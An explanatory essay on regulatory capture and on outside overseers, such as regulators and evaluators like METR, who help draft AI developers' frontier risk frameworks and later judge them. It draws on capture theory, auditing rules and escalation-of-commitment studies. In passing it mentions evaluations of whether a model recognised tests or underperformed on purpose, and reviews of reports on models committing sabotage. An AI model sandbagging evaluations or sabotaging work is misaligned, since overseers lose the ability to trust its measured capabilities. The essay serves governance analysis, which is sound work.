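# Regulators who help design the standards they later enforce, and the risk of capture

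## What does it mean for an overseer to help design the rules it will enforce?

An overseer is any body that checks a company or a public agency from outside. Some are regulators, with legal power to enforce rules. Others are legislative committees, government testing institutes or independent evaluators. Many also help design the rules, either by drafting them with an industry or by suggesting changes to a company's draft. Later they must judge whether the company kept the rules and whether the rules were good enough.

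Helping to design the rules appeals to an overseer because one who waits for the finished text can only object to it. The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry, through its own efforts, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. This question matters now for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they write many of the rules on severe risk themselves and some ask outsiders for comments.

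It helps to distinguish three jobs. Setting a standard means deciding how safe is safe enough. Advising means telling a firm how it might meet the standard. Judging compliance means deciding whether the firm met it. A town might give these jobs to a council that passes the fire code, a consultant who tells the architect where the escape stairs should go, and an inspector who checks the building against the code. If the inspector also designed the stairs, they would partly be checking their own work.

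For AI models sold in Europe, the European Commission already plays some part in interpreting the rules, helping developers comply and enforcing the rules. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and will guide its enforcement. Since August 2025, the Commission has expected developers to collaborate informally with the technical staff of its AI Office, which also helps them comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers.

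### What a risk framework contains

A risk framework is a developer's written rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a good example. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the fourth version Google DeepMind has published since May 2024.

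The framework starts from capability thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. To set them, Google identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyber attacks, the manipulation of people, and AI research. A model reaches the highest research level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not yet severe.

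Before first releasing a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" and tries to give the model the kind of extra tools and computing power that users are likely to add later. It sets an alert threshold for each critical level, which a model should reach before it can cross the critical level between two assessments. An alert leads to a closer look and a response plan. If Google concludes that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

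Security measures then protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering. Deployment measures, such as safety training, monitoring and checks on who the users are, make a released model harder to misuse. For a model at a critical level, Google's staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The decision belongs to an internal body that Google calls the "appropriate governance function" and does not identify further. Google does not define "acceptable" with a number. It grants that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and for misuse risks it considers, among other things, whether other companies' public models are just as capable and less well guarded. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and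 the external accountability limited. That seems fair, as the section is one paragraph long. Governments' main role is to receive information, which Google "aims" to share if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Google applies the document in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model against the levels one risk at a time. Separate sections cover independent outside testing and whether the model recognised tests or underperformed on purpose.

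### Four ways to divide the work

An overseer can help design rules at several stages, and the arrangements differ in who drafts the rules, how binding comments are, and how much the public can see.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Does the overseer's comment bind anyone? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rule-writing | Regulator and industry together | Yes, once it is part of a text with the law behind it | Often the drafts, seldom every meeting |
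| Informal comment | The firm | No | Only if one side publishes it |
| Formal approval | The firm | Yes: without the regulator's consent the firm cannot go ahead | Usually the decision, often not the talks before it |
| Evaluator as designer and reviewer | The firm, with the evaluator's help or from its template | No | As much as the evaluator is free to publish |

The nearest AI example of joint rule-writing is the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Industry can also shape a law well before a drafting group meets. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act. An outsider's advice on a company's voluntary framework may therefore end up in a statute.

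A firm can accept or ignore informal comments. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes to the company's framework, and the board approves them after consulting a group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and it "usually" asks trusted outsiders for early feedback, which it does not promise to publish. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

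The advice may not last, either. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said that it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It published four more versions by July, and its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists the July text, version 3.4, as current. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its own rules in August 2026, after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Companies can also keep writing their own frameworks under new laws. To explain how its practices line up with the Californian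 act and the EU code, OpenAI (2026) wrote another one.

Formal approval gives the regulator a veto and makes it answerable for its decision. If the approved rules prove too lax, the firm will point out that the regulator approved them. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate.

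METR is the obvious example of an evaluator that helped design the rules and later reviewed a developer's work. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the group was called ARC Evals, set out what a developer's policy should contain, including opportunities for third-party critique and safeguards against rushed or opaque changes. elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, credits ARC Evals with the proposal and Anthropic with implementing a version of it. Two years later METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) then reviewed two successive versions of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and METR (2026) twice reviewed the section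 of a later report on AI automating research. In both cases METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the changes METR had seen. Outsiders can follow much of the exchange, but they cannot read the unredacted text.

METR's role falls short of reviewing its own work, because it supplied a template rather than Anthropic's wording, and it reviewed the company's risk reports rather than the policy. But Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules do not cover earlier advice, so they would not exclude a reviewer who had drafted part of the policy. Anthropic rules out reviewers with a financial stake in the company or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff, and it wants people whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on such companies.

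### Compliance and adequacy: an invented example

Google's thresholds are in words, but the difficulty is easier to see with numbers, as in this invented case. A developer drafts a framework under which it will halt a release if the model succeeds in 50% of trials of a dangerous task. An overseer reads the draft and informally suggests 20%. The developer settles on 30%. Later, a new model scores 28%. The developer releases it, and it causes serious harm.

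The developer kept its rule, because 28 is less than 30, and no earlier conversation changes that. The result is still open to some argument. If the developer ran 100 trials, a score of 28% is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 20% to 37%, and testers who made little effort would have produced a lower score than testers who tried hard. An inquiry would have to look into both points, but the overseer has little at stake in them, and another examiner could repeat the work from the test records.

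The overseer is poorly placed to judge whether the 30% threshold was adequate, because it took part in the conversation that produced the figure and raised no public objection. The harm alone doesn't settle the question, since a sensible threshold will sometimes let a harmful model through. If the overseer now calls 30% reckless, the developer will ask why it kept quiet, and if it calls 30% reasonable, everyone else will suspect it of defending a compromise it helped to make. It could also be biased against the threshold, since an overseer that asked for 20% may be keen to prove it was right. Without a record of the exchange, outsiders can't tell which way it might be biased. The temptation to defend the threshold would be stronger still if the developer had accepted 20% and a model scoring 18% had done the damage, because the overseer would then be judging its own number.

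A developer can also break a rule without apparent harm. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That may well have been sensible, but Anthropic had written the rule, broken it, assessed the breach and then relaxed the rule. Checking compliance also revealed a problem with the policy's adequacy. Another lapse involved its requirement for a safety margin covering a sixfold scale-up of the model, and Anthropic said its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

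On paper, both companies separate the question of whether the framework is appropriate from the question of whether the company followed it. Google assesses each in its yearly review, and corporate bodies review the result. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External reviewers of its Risk Reports assess the substance. The policy requires an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models that could automate AI research and has redactions that keep readers from judging its conclusions.

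Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Under such a principle, a regulator can hardly find a breach without deciding whether the developer's measures were good enough, so it cannot just check compliance and leave that judgement to others. Schuett and colleagues recommend this approach partly because they assume that regulators are better at assessing company practices than at writing detailed rules. If so, giving early advice endangers the judgement that regulators are best placed to make. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and early contact with developers is one way to get more of both.

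One hypothesis is that early input from overseers improves the standard. In the invented case, it lowered the threshold from 50% to 30%, so models that score in between are no longer released. The other is that early input makes overseers slower to find fault with rules they helped to shape. The drawbacks are much easier to see than the benefits, because a released model that scored 28% gets an inquiry, while nobody hears about the one that scored 40% and was never released. A fair test therefore has to compare cases where overseers commented on drafts with cases where they did not, and measure both whether the standards were better and whether the overseers later criticised them less readily.

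## What is regulatory capture, and how can it be shown?

People accuse regulators of "capture" over bribery, lobbying, and almost any rule that a company likes. For some seventy years, scholars have tried to explain more precisely why an agency founded to restrain an industry might end up serving it, and how to tell whether it has.

### Ageing agencies and a market for rules

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave an early account of capture in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes the life cycle of American regulatory commissions. During gestation, public anger about some abuse builds until the legislature passes a law. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and the industry fights it. By maturity the public has lost interest, so officials deal mostly with people from the industry and start to value good relations with them. In old age the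 commission mostly protects the industry's position.

The Chicago economist George Stigler thought that most regulatory commissions had never served the public, whereas Bernstein thought that they started out well and declined. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself and the rules work mainly for its benefit. His argument rests on how gains and losses are spread. Suppose a rule costs each of 60 million consumers a dollar a year and gives each of ten firms four million dollars. The public loses 60 million and the firms gain only 40 million. But consumers won't bother to fight over a dollar, while each firm can afford lawyers, campaign contributions and a trade association. A politician who refuses the firms therefore faces ten determined opponents and gains hardly any votes.

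Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive because it would have to be shared with new competitors. By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery.

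Stigler's evidence was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways but could hardly compete over long distances, so railways with short average hauls had the most to gain from tight limits. Across the 48 states, each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored the railways more openly, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

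A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker support. Stigler expected large and urban occupations to be licensed earlier, but only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine had the predicted sign. Even the trucking result could have another explanation. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, which is what we would expect if legislatures were trying to prevent road damage.

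Stigler's article became the standard reference for capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it. A reassessment in ProMarket, an online magazine on economics and politics, put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gave the "as a rule" sentence as the main example.

### The price of an honest report

In Stigler's account, industries buy regulation from politicians, and officials barely appear. Laffont and Tirole (1988) focused on officials in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1991, and asked what it takes to make officials report what they know.

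In their model, a legislature pays a monopoly to produce something. The firm's costs may be naturally low or naturally high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm profits by posing as a high-cost one, because the legislature then pays it for effort it never had to make. So the legislature relies on an agency to investigate, which may find hard evidence of the true costs or nothing at all. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it finds and report that it found nothing.

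Suppose the agency discovers that the firm's costs are low, and that burying the finding would be worth 100 to the firm. The firm can offer the official something for their silence, but favours lose value on the way. A bribe carries the risk of prosecution, and an official would rather have the money than an expensive dinner. Say that each unit of benefit the official enjoys costs the firm 1.25. The most the firm can offer is then 100 / 1.25 = 80. If an honest report earns the official at least 80 more than silence would, the firm cannot outbid the legislature. In general:

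(cost to the firm of one unit of favour) × (official's reward for reporting) ≥ (value to the firm of hiding the finding)

The legislature can therefore pay the agency the 80. It can also make favours more expensive: if stricter ethics rules raised the cost from 1.25 to 2, the firm could offer only 50. Or it can reduce what the firm gains from hiding the finding. If that were worth 60 instead of 100, a reward of 48 would be enough. But the secret is valuable because the firm keeps part of whatever it saves. Reducing its value means moving towards a contract that reimburses costs, which gives the firm little reason to cut them. In Laffont and Tirole's solution, the legislature both rewards the agency for evidence and weakens the firm's incentives, and consumers pay a somewhat higher price.

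Nobody takes a bribe in this solution, because the legislature has designed the scheme to make bribery pointless. But the threat of capture still leads to weaker incentives and higher prices, so an agency's clean record doesn't show that the threat did the public no harm.

Laffont and Tirole note that the "favours" can also be future jobs, friendships, or a firm's willingness to refrain from criticising the agency in public. A job may even work better than a bribe. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that when a firm openly hires former regulators, current ones learn that it rewards leniency. The paper also finds that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than deciding whether to allow them based on what the regulator reported.

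In the model, a strong lobby opposed to the firm can make capture worse. Suppose environmentalists want a polluting plant to produce less. When the legislature doesn't know the plant's true costs, it settles for lower output, so the environmentalists, like the firm, gain if the agency hides its evidence of those costs. If the plant is too important to close, a stronger environmental lobby raises the firm's profit. Laffont and Tirole make an exception for groups that act as watchdogs and supply their own information. Tripartism gives a public-interest group access to the regulator's information and a part in the regulator's dealings with the firm, in the hope that the group will play this role.

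The remedy depends on the overseer filing a report that someone can reward. An overseer that comments privately on a company's draft usually files no report. If it notices a weakness and says nothing, a legislature will not know there was anything to reward or punish, while the company can still offer it goodwill and continued access.

### Influence without favours

Even an official who would refuse a bribe can lose control of a rule. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens to American agencies when they receive too much paperwork. The law requires an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule but sets no limit on the length of comments. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the pages, margins and font size of lawyers' briefs. A company with enough engineers and lawyers can send an agency letters, data, memoranda and petitions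 for years, and can threaten to sue over any point the agency misses.

Public-interest groups have to read all this to keep up, which raises their costs. The dispute also becomes so technical that they struggle to explain to donors why it matters, and some drop out halfway through. This leaves the agency with a one-sided record, and only the industry is likely to sue. Tired staff may be relieved when the industry offers to write the text. Secrecy has a similar effect, because outsiders must spend more to find anything out. In Wagner's account, this can happen even to officials determined to resist it, and even when no company set out to manipulate anyone.

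Cultural capture works through officials' beliefs. Engstrom (2013) called it "the creeping colonization of ideas". Kwak (2013) argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people they think have higher status, or people in their social circle. According to ProMarket's summary of Kwak's work, the financial industry seems to have won over federal regulators before the financial crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. Material interests can influence officials in the same direction at the same time. Cultural capture is also harder to prove, because the official sincerely agrees with the industry.

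These two kinds fit informal advice much better than bribery does. Tai (2019) lists advisory committees, written comments and testimony at hearings among an industry's formal channels to regulators, and personal meetings and social gatherings among the informal ones. Someone who advises an AI developer on its risk framework will probably hold many small meetings with the developer's safety staff, who know far more about the model and may have similar training. The adviser's comments bind nobody, so a company would have little reason to buy them, and it may not need to. After several months the adviser may see the threshold as the staff do, either because the staff have taught the adviser something true or because the adviser has grown used to their assumptions, and an outsider cannot tell which.

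Auditors use the term "self-review threat" for leniency towards work one helped to produce. This is a separate problem from capture, because it could arise even if the company made no attempt to influence anyone.

### Three things an accuser must show

Carpenter and Moss (2013) start their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection they edited, from the complaint that most accusations of capture lack a careful causal argument. The definition of capture used so far is essentially theirs. It requires that the shift towards the industry's interests come from the industry's own "intent and action", as Philip Wallach quotes it in a review of the book.

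Anyone alleging capture must therefore do three things. They must say which policy would serve the public, in enough detail for others to dispute it. They must show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. And they must show that the industry's deliberate efforts to cause this shift explain a good part of it.

The hypothetical case of the 30% threshold, where the developer had drafted 50% and the overseer had privately suggested 20%, shows how hard capture is to show. An accuser could point to the private conversation and to a final figure laxer than the one the overseer wanted. But they would first have to defend some figure, say 20%, as the right one, and the threshold had moved towards that figure. They would then need to show that, without the private talks, the overseer would have demanded 20% in public and got it, and that the company used the talks to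 prevent this. A list of meetings would not show that, though internal emails might.

Another reason frequent contact is weak evidence of capture is that a regulator will also meet a company often when investigating it aggressively, and may hardly meet it at all after giving up on enforcement. A rule that pleases the industry is weak evidence too, because the industry may have been right, or a tight budget or a hostile court may have led to the same rule without any lobbying. Companies also tend to ask for what they think they can get, which makes them look more influential than they are.

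The requirement of intent in Carpenter and Moss's test fits awkwardly with Wagner's work. If an agency is overwhelmed by documents that nobody sent for that purpose, this would not qualify as capture under the test, though the public loses just as much. A study of whether early advice weakens an overseer should count that loss, whether or not it is called capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a completely new policy and agency. It is weak if the industry's influence makes the regulation less useful but the public is still better off than without it. For example, capture is weak if a threshold of 20% would be best, lobbying raises it to 30%, and the company would release models that score 50% if there were no rule. If the company instead persuaded the regulator to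 set the threshold at 50% and demand a licence that only its largest rivals could afford, the rule might well leave the public worse off than no rule.

Weak capture is a reason to repair a regulatory system. According to a ProMarket article on weak and strong capture, capture alone rarely justifies scrapping a system, and it is difficult to measure. In their concluding chapter, Moss and Carpenter argue that past claims of capture were often greatly exaggerated, as if agencies had no defences. The defences they list include judicial review, the press, public comment periods and standardised cost-benefit analysis.

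### Air pollution rules and patent examiners

Contact with an agency before it publishes a draft rule is the case closest to informal advice. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, counted the informal contacts recorded in the US Environmental Protection Agency's files on its hazardous air pollutant rules. It found that, before the agency opened its proposals to public comment, industry had far more of these contacts than public-interest groups did.

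The count of contacts is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of capture, because it doesn't show what the rules would have said without those contacts. In 2010, citing an earlier manuscript of the study, Wagner wrote that the lopsided pressure probably influences at least some of the choices in a final rule.

Studies of the formal stage have also had mixed results, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Early studies of public comments found little sign that business had outsized influence. Later ones, with more data, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did have outsized influence. Love then studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves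 in court. A rule may therefore cite a company's comments often even if they had little effect on it.

Patent examiners allow a cleaner test because each of them decides many similar cases. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) used US patent office records to study examiners who left for private firms, comparing their decisions on applications from their future employers with those on other applications. The examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of the leniency extended to other prospective employers, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring, which suggests that firms weren't simply hiring examiners who already admired their work. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, judging by how often later patents cited them.

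This comes closer to meeting the three tests than the contact counts do. The public interest is reasonably clear (an invention should get a patent on its merits), and the comparison shows that examiners departed from it in the firms' favour. The evidence is weakest on intent, because an examiner hoping for a job can go easy on a firm that never asked for it. AI evaluators are also only loosely comparable, since an examiner makes a binding decision worth money to the applicant and an evaluator commenting on a draft does not. But some evaluators later judge a model, and many could probably find work at the companies they assess.

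### Evidence from AI policy

There is less research on capture in AI policy, and it mostly describes possible routes. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 mechanisms and reports interviews with 17 experts from universities, government and civil society in the United States. The table follows the paper's grouping of the mechanisms, and the last column adds an invented example for an overseer who comments on a developer's draft.

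| Group | Mechanisms | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | The developer argues for its threshold in a private meeting |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door | A commenter hopes to work for the developer |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | The developer chooses which test results the commenter sees |
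| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | The commenter studied with the developer's researchers and admires them |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture; capture of private regulators; public relations; media capture | The developer funds the research that the commenter relies on |

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in ten and information management in nine. The interviewees used "agenda-setting" to mean that companies steer debate towards some problems and away from others, and supply the default standards and measures. This fairly describes how companies' risk frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. To establish that this was capture, someone would have to show that better laws were available.

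The interviews record the beliefs of only 17 informed people. A mechanism that 15 of them mention may just be the easiest to see, while cultural capture is hard to notice from within. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when there is also a bad outcome. They regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, since companies have expertise that regulators lack. "Capture of private regulators" is the item most relevant to outside evaluators, because it covers auditors and standards bodies that do a regulator's work without being regulators.

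Tran and colleagues tried to observe information capture more directly. They examined 40 federal requests for comment on AI, from ten agencies, each of which had led to some government response. The requests drew 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed very short ones, mass campaigns and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On test documents, it found 81% to 90% of the citations human readers had marked, depending on the type.

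For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture, in which companies flood agencies with technical evidence.

The word "alone" matters, and the study's design may also understate how much information companies submit. Wagner's concern is volume, but the study compares comments at equal length, which leaves out part of that volume. It also excludes reports attached to comments, where a company might well put its technical detail. Citations are a poor measure of a company's private test results, which nobody else can cite or check. The study does make it less likely that AI companies dominate the public record by overwhelming officials with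 studies. It doesn't show what companies tell officials in meetings, where informal advice is given.

### When fear of capture becomes a case against regulation

One response to the risk of capture is to write fewer rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that statutes aimed at a particular technology tend to entrench big companies, because those companies are best organised to shape such statutes. Dickinson thinks judges should mostly apply existing law on fraud, injury and contracts to AI, and that legal change should be rare, modest and general.

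The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists support a ban on selling alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly welcome it because it helps their business. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the sincere Baptists, and large AI companies are the bootleggers, who hope that expensive rules will hold back smaller rivals. R Street prefers private governance, in which competing organisations set standards and lose customers if their assurances prove worthless.

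The bootlegger argument has some force against a costly licence that every developer must hold, but much less against rules that apply only to the largest developers, because those rules don't raise small rivals' costs. Private governance can be captured too. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model, but the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and many with top ratings collapsed in the 2008 crisis. Wei and colleagues count weak regulation, or none at all, among the possible results of capture, and they question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of it.

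*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that officials learn what a technology does by watching people use it, but meanwhile the industry grows and gains political power. By the time officials know which rules they want, they may be too weak to impose them. The paper's example is the crypto industry, whose high market valuations funded the largest political contributions of the 2024 US election cycle.

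Early companies can also lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach, and newcomers may then copy that approach to avoid a political fight they would lose. This is a danger when an overseer helps the leading developers write their rules, because its advice may improve the rules but still fit them to the companies that took part. Callander suggests giving authority early to an independent agency, preferably a new one created for AI, but concedes that the industry could capture that agency too. The legislature would have to decide, while it still has the power to, whether lawyers, economists or people trained in the technology should run the agency.

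## Why might giving advice make an overseer a weaker judge?

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires an industry that sets out to influence its regulator, but an overseer can grow lenient without that. Suppose an honest official comments on a developer's draft and a year later has to decide whether the rules were good enough. Nobody at the company has flattered them or hinted at a job. They may still trust their earlier work without checking it again, or defend an opinion because they have already expressed it. The law may hold them to what they said. The company's draft may have shaped what they thought to look for, and a harsh verdict may expose their own mistake. These five mechanisms work through the official's own part in the rules, whereas information capture and cultural capture, which can also affect honest officials, work through the industry's facts and outlook.

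A hypothetical case is useful for testing all of these explanations. Suppose a developer drafts a threshold of 50%, the overseer suggests 20%, and the final rule sets it at 30%. A model that scores 28%, below the threshold, then does serious harm.

### Checking one's own work

Accountants have the most detailed rules on this problem, because audit firms check companies' accounts and also sell companies other services. The international code of ethics from IESBA (2025), the profession's ethical standards board, defines a self-review threat as the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work when they rely on it for a current task. The earlier work may be their own or a colleague's.

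The ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026) requires chartered accountants in England and Wales to assess threats using the "reasonable and informed third party test". Under this test, they must consider what a sensible outsider who knew the facts would probably conclude, regardless of whether they feel unbiased themselves.

The international code is strictest for audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. An audit firm may not sell these clients any service that might create a self-review threat, whatever safeguards it offers. It may still advise them on matters that come up during the audit, if the client's managers make the decisions. An auditor can therefore tell a bank that a financial control is weak, but can't design the new one. By analogy, an overseer could tell a developer that 50% is too lax and explain why, as an auditor may do, but supplying the 20% figure is closer to designing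 the control.

American law bars auditors from providing certain other services to the listed companies they audit. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the previous year's audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Under the provision now in the US Code (2019), an auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work or run its internal audit, all of which could leave auditors checking their own work. The ban also covers management functions, investment banking and legal services, where the main worry is that auditors will take the client's side. Auditors may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand.

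Studies of whether non-audit services made audits worse have had mixed results. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign that a company has adjusted its accounts to reach a target. But Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no significant link between non-audit fees and whether auditors warned that a company might not survive.

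The most relevant null result comes from William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004), who studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors to design financial systems or do internal audits, even though these services most plainly leave auditors checking their own work. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned more about the business.

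These results should lower our estimate of how much damage self-review does, at least among auditors, but they are weaker evidence about AI. An auditor who misses an error can face a lawsuit, and detailed accounting standards make many errors easy to recognise. An evaluator deciding whether a risk was "acceptable" faces no such legal threat and has no such standards to follow. Fees are also a crude measure of self-review, because an auditor may go easy on a client to keep the income.

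In the threshold case, self-review would look like ordinary diligence. The overseer would go through the test records but might never recalculate whether 30% was safe, because it would think it had already checked that when it read the draft.

### Defending an earlier view

An overseer that reopens the question may still lean towards its old answer. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, in which people who are responsible for a decision stick with it, or invest more in it, after it starts to go wrong. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with students who chose where a company should invest and then learned that the investment had done badly.

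Hiring is a useful comparison because managers often have to judge employees they helped choose. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, describe a field study that F. David Schoorman published in 1988, in which supervisors in a large public organisation rated their real employees. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring an employee and agreed with the choice gave higher ratings than those who had played no part. Supervisors who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings, though this effect was weaker.

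The second finding may not be real. Schoorman's original analysis did not support it, but a later reanalysis by Schoorman and two colleagues did. *Escalation of commitment and nonorthogonal analysis of variance* (Kirkpatrick and Nezlek, 1993) argued that the reanalysis was flawed and the original conclusion correct. *Bias in Performance Ratings* (Slaughter and Greguras, 2008), a laboratory study with 210 participants, also found that people overrated the candidate they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had rejected.

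In the threshold case, the overseer asked for 20% and got 30%, so it resembles a supervisor whose preferred candidate lost. The evidence that such supervisors judge harshly is disputed. If the developer had accepted 20%, the overseer would resemble a supervisor whose preferred candidate was chosen, and the evidence that those supervisors are lenient is much firmer. A developer that takes advice, even in good faith, may therefore end up with a more lenient judge than one that ignores it.

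Schoorman had no independent measure of how good the employees were, so we can't tell whose ratings were right. The supervisors who helped hire them might simply have known them better. To address this, Angelovski and colleagues paid people to play managers and employees in a laboratory. Each manager recommended one candidate, then had to work with that person, a candidate they had passed over, and an employee they had no say in choosing. The employees answered two questions about a short business case. The managers and three outside experts rated the answers, with the experts' ratings serving as the baseline.

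Managers were biased in all four versions of the experiment, either in favour of the candidate they had recommended or against the one they had rejected. Having money at stake or having done the task themselves made them less lenient towards both, but their bias then showed as harshness towards the rejected candidate. Managers who were better at the task were more biased, which Angelovski and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. In three versions, employees who had no part in the hiring also favoured the manager's choice. A colleague who knows what an overseer recommended may therefore be a less independent check than they appear.

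An adviser, unlike a manager, doesn't make the final decision. In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance*, Kramer and Maas (2020) studied a case closer to the adviser's. Their participants only recommended for or against an employee's promotion, then evaluated the employee's performance.

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from banks. A bank that expects a loan to fail should set money aside for the loss and eventually write the loan off, but doing so means admitting that someone made a bad loan. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for losses and more write-offs, but neither predicted turnover, so the link isn't simply due to banks sacking managers over bad loans.

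That fits the theory that the old managers were protecting their own decisions, but new managers have other reasons to be pessimistic. They can blame early losses on their predecessors, and they don't know the borrowers. In India, the heads of government-controlled banks must retire at a fixed age, so researchers can study leadership changes unrelated to performance. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, found that incoming chief executives at these banks also raised provisions and cut lending. The banks' share prices then fell, and they found that banks' habit of propping up bad borrowers could not explain the results. That looks more like caution from people who lack information than the discovery of hidden losses.

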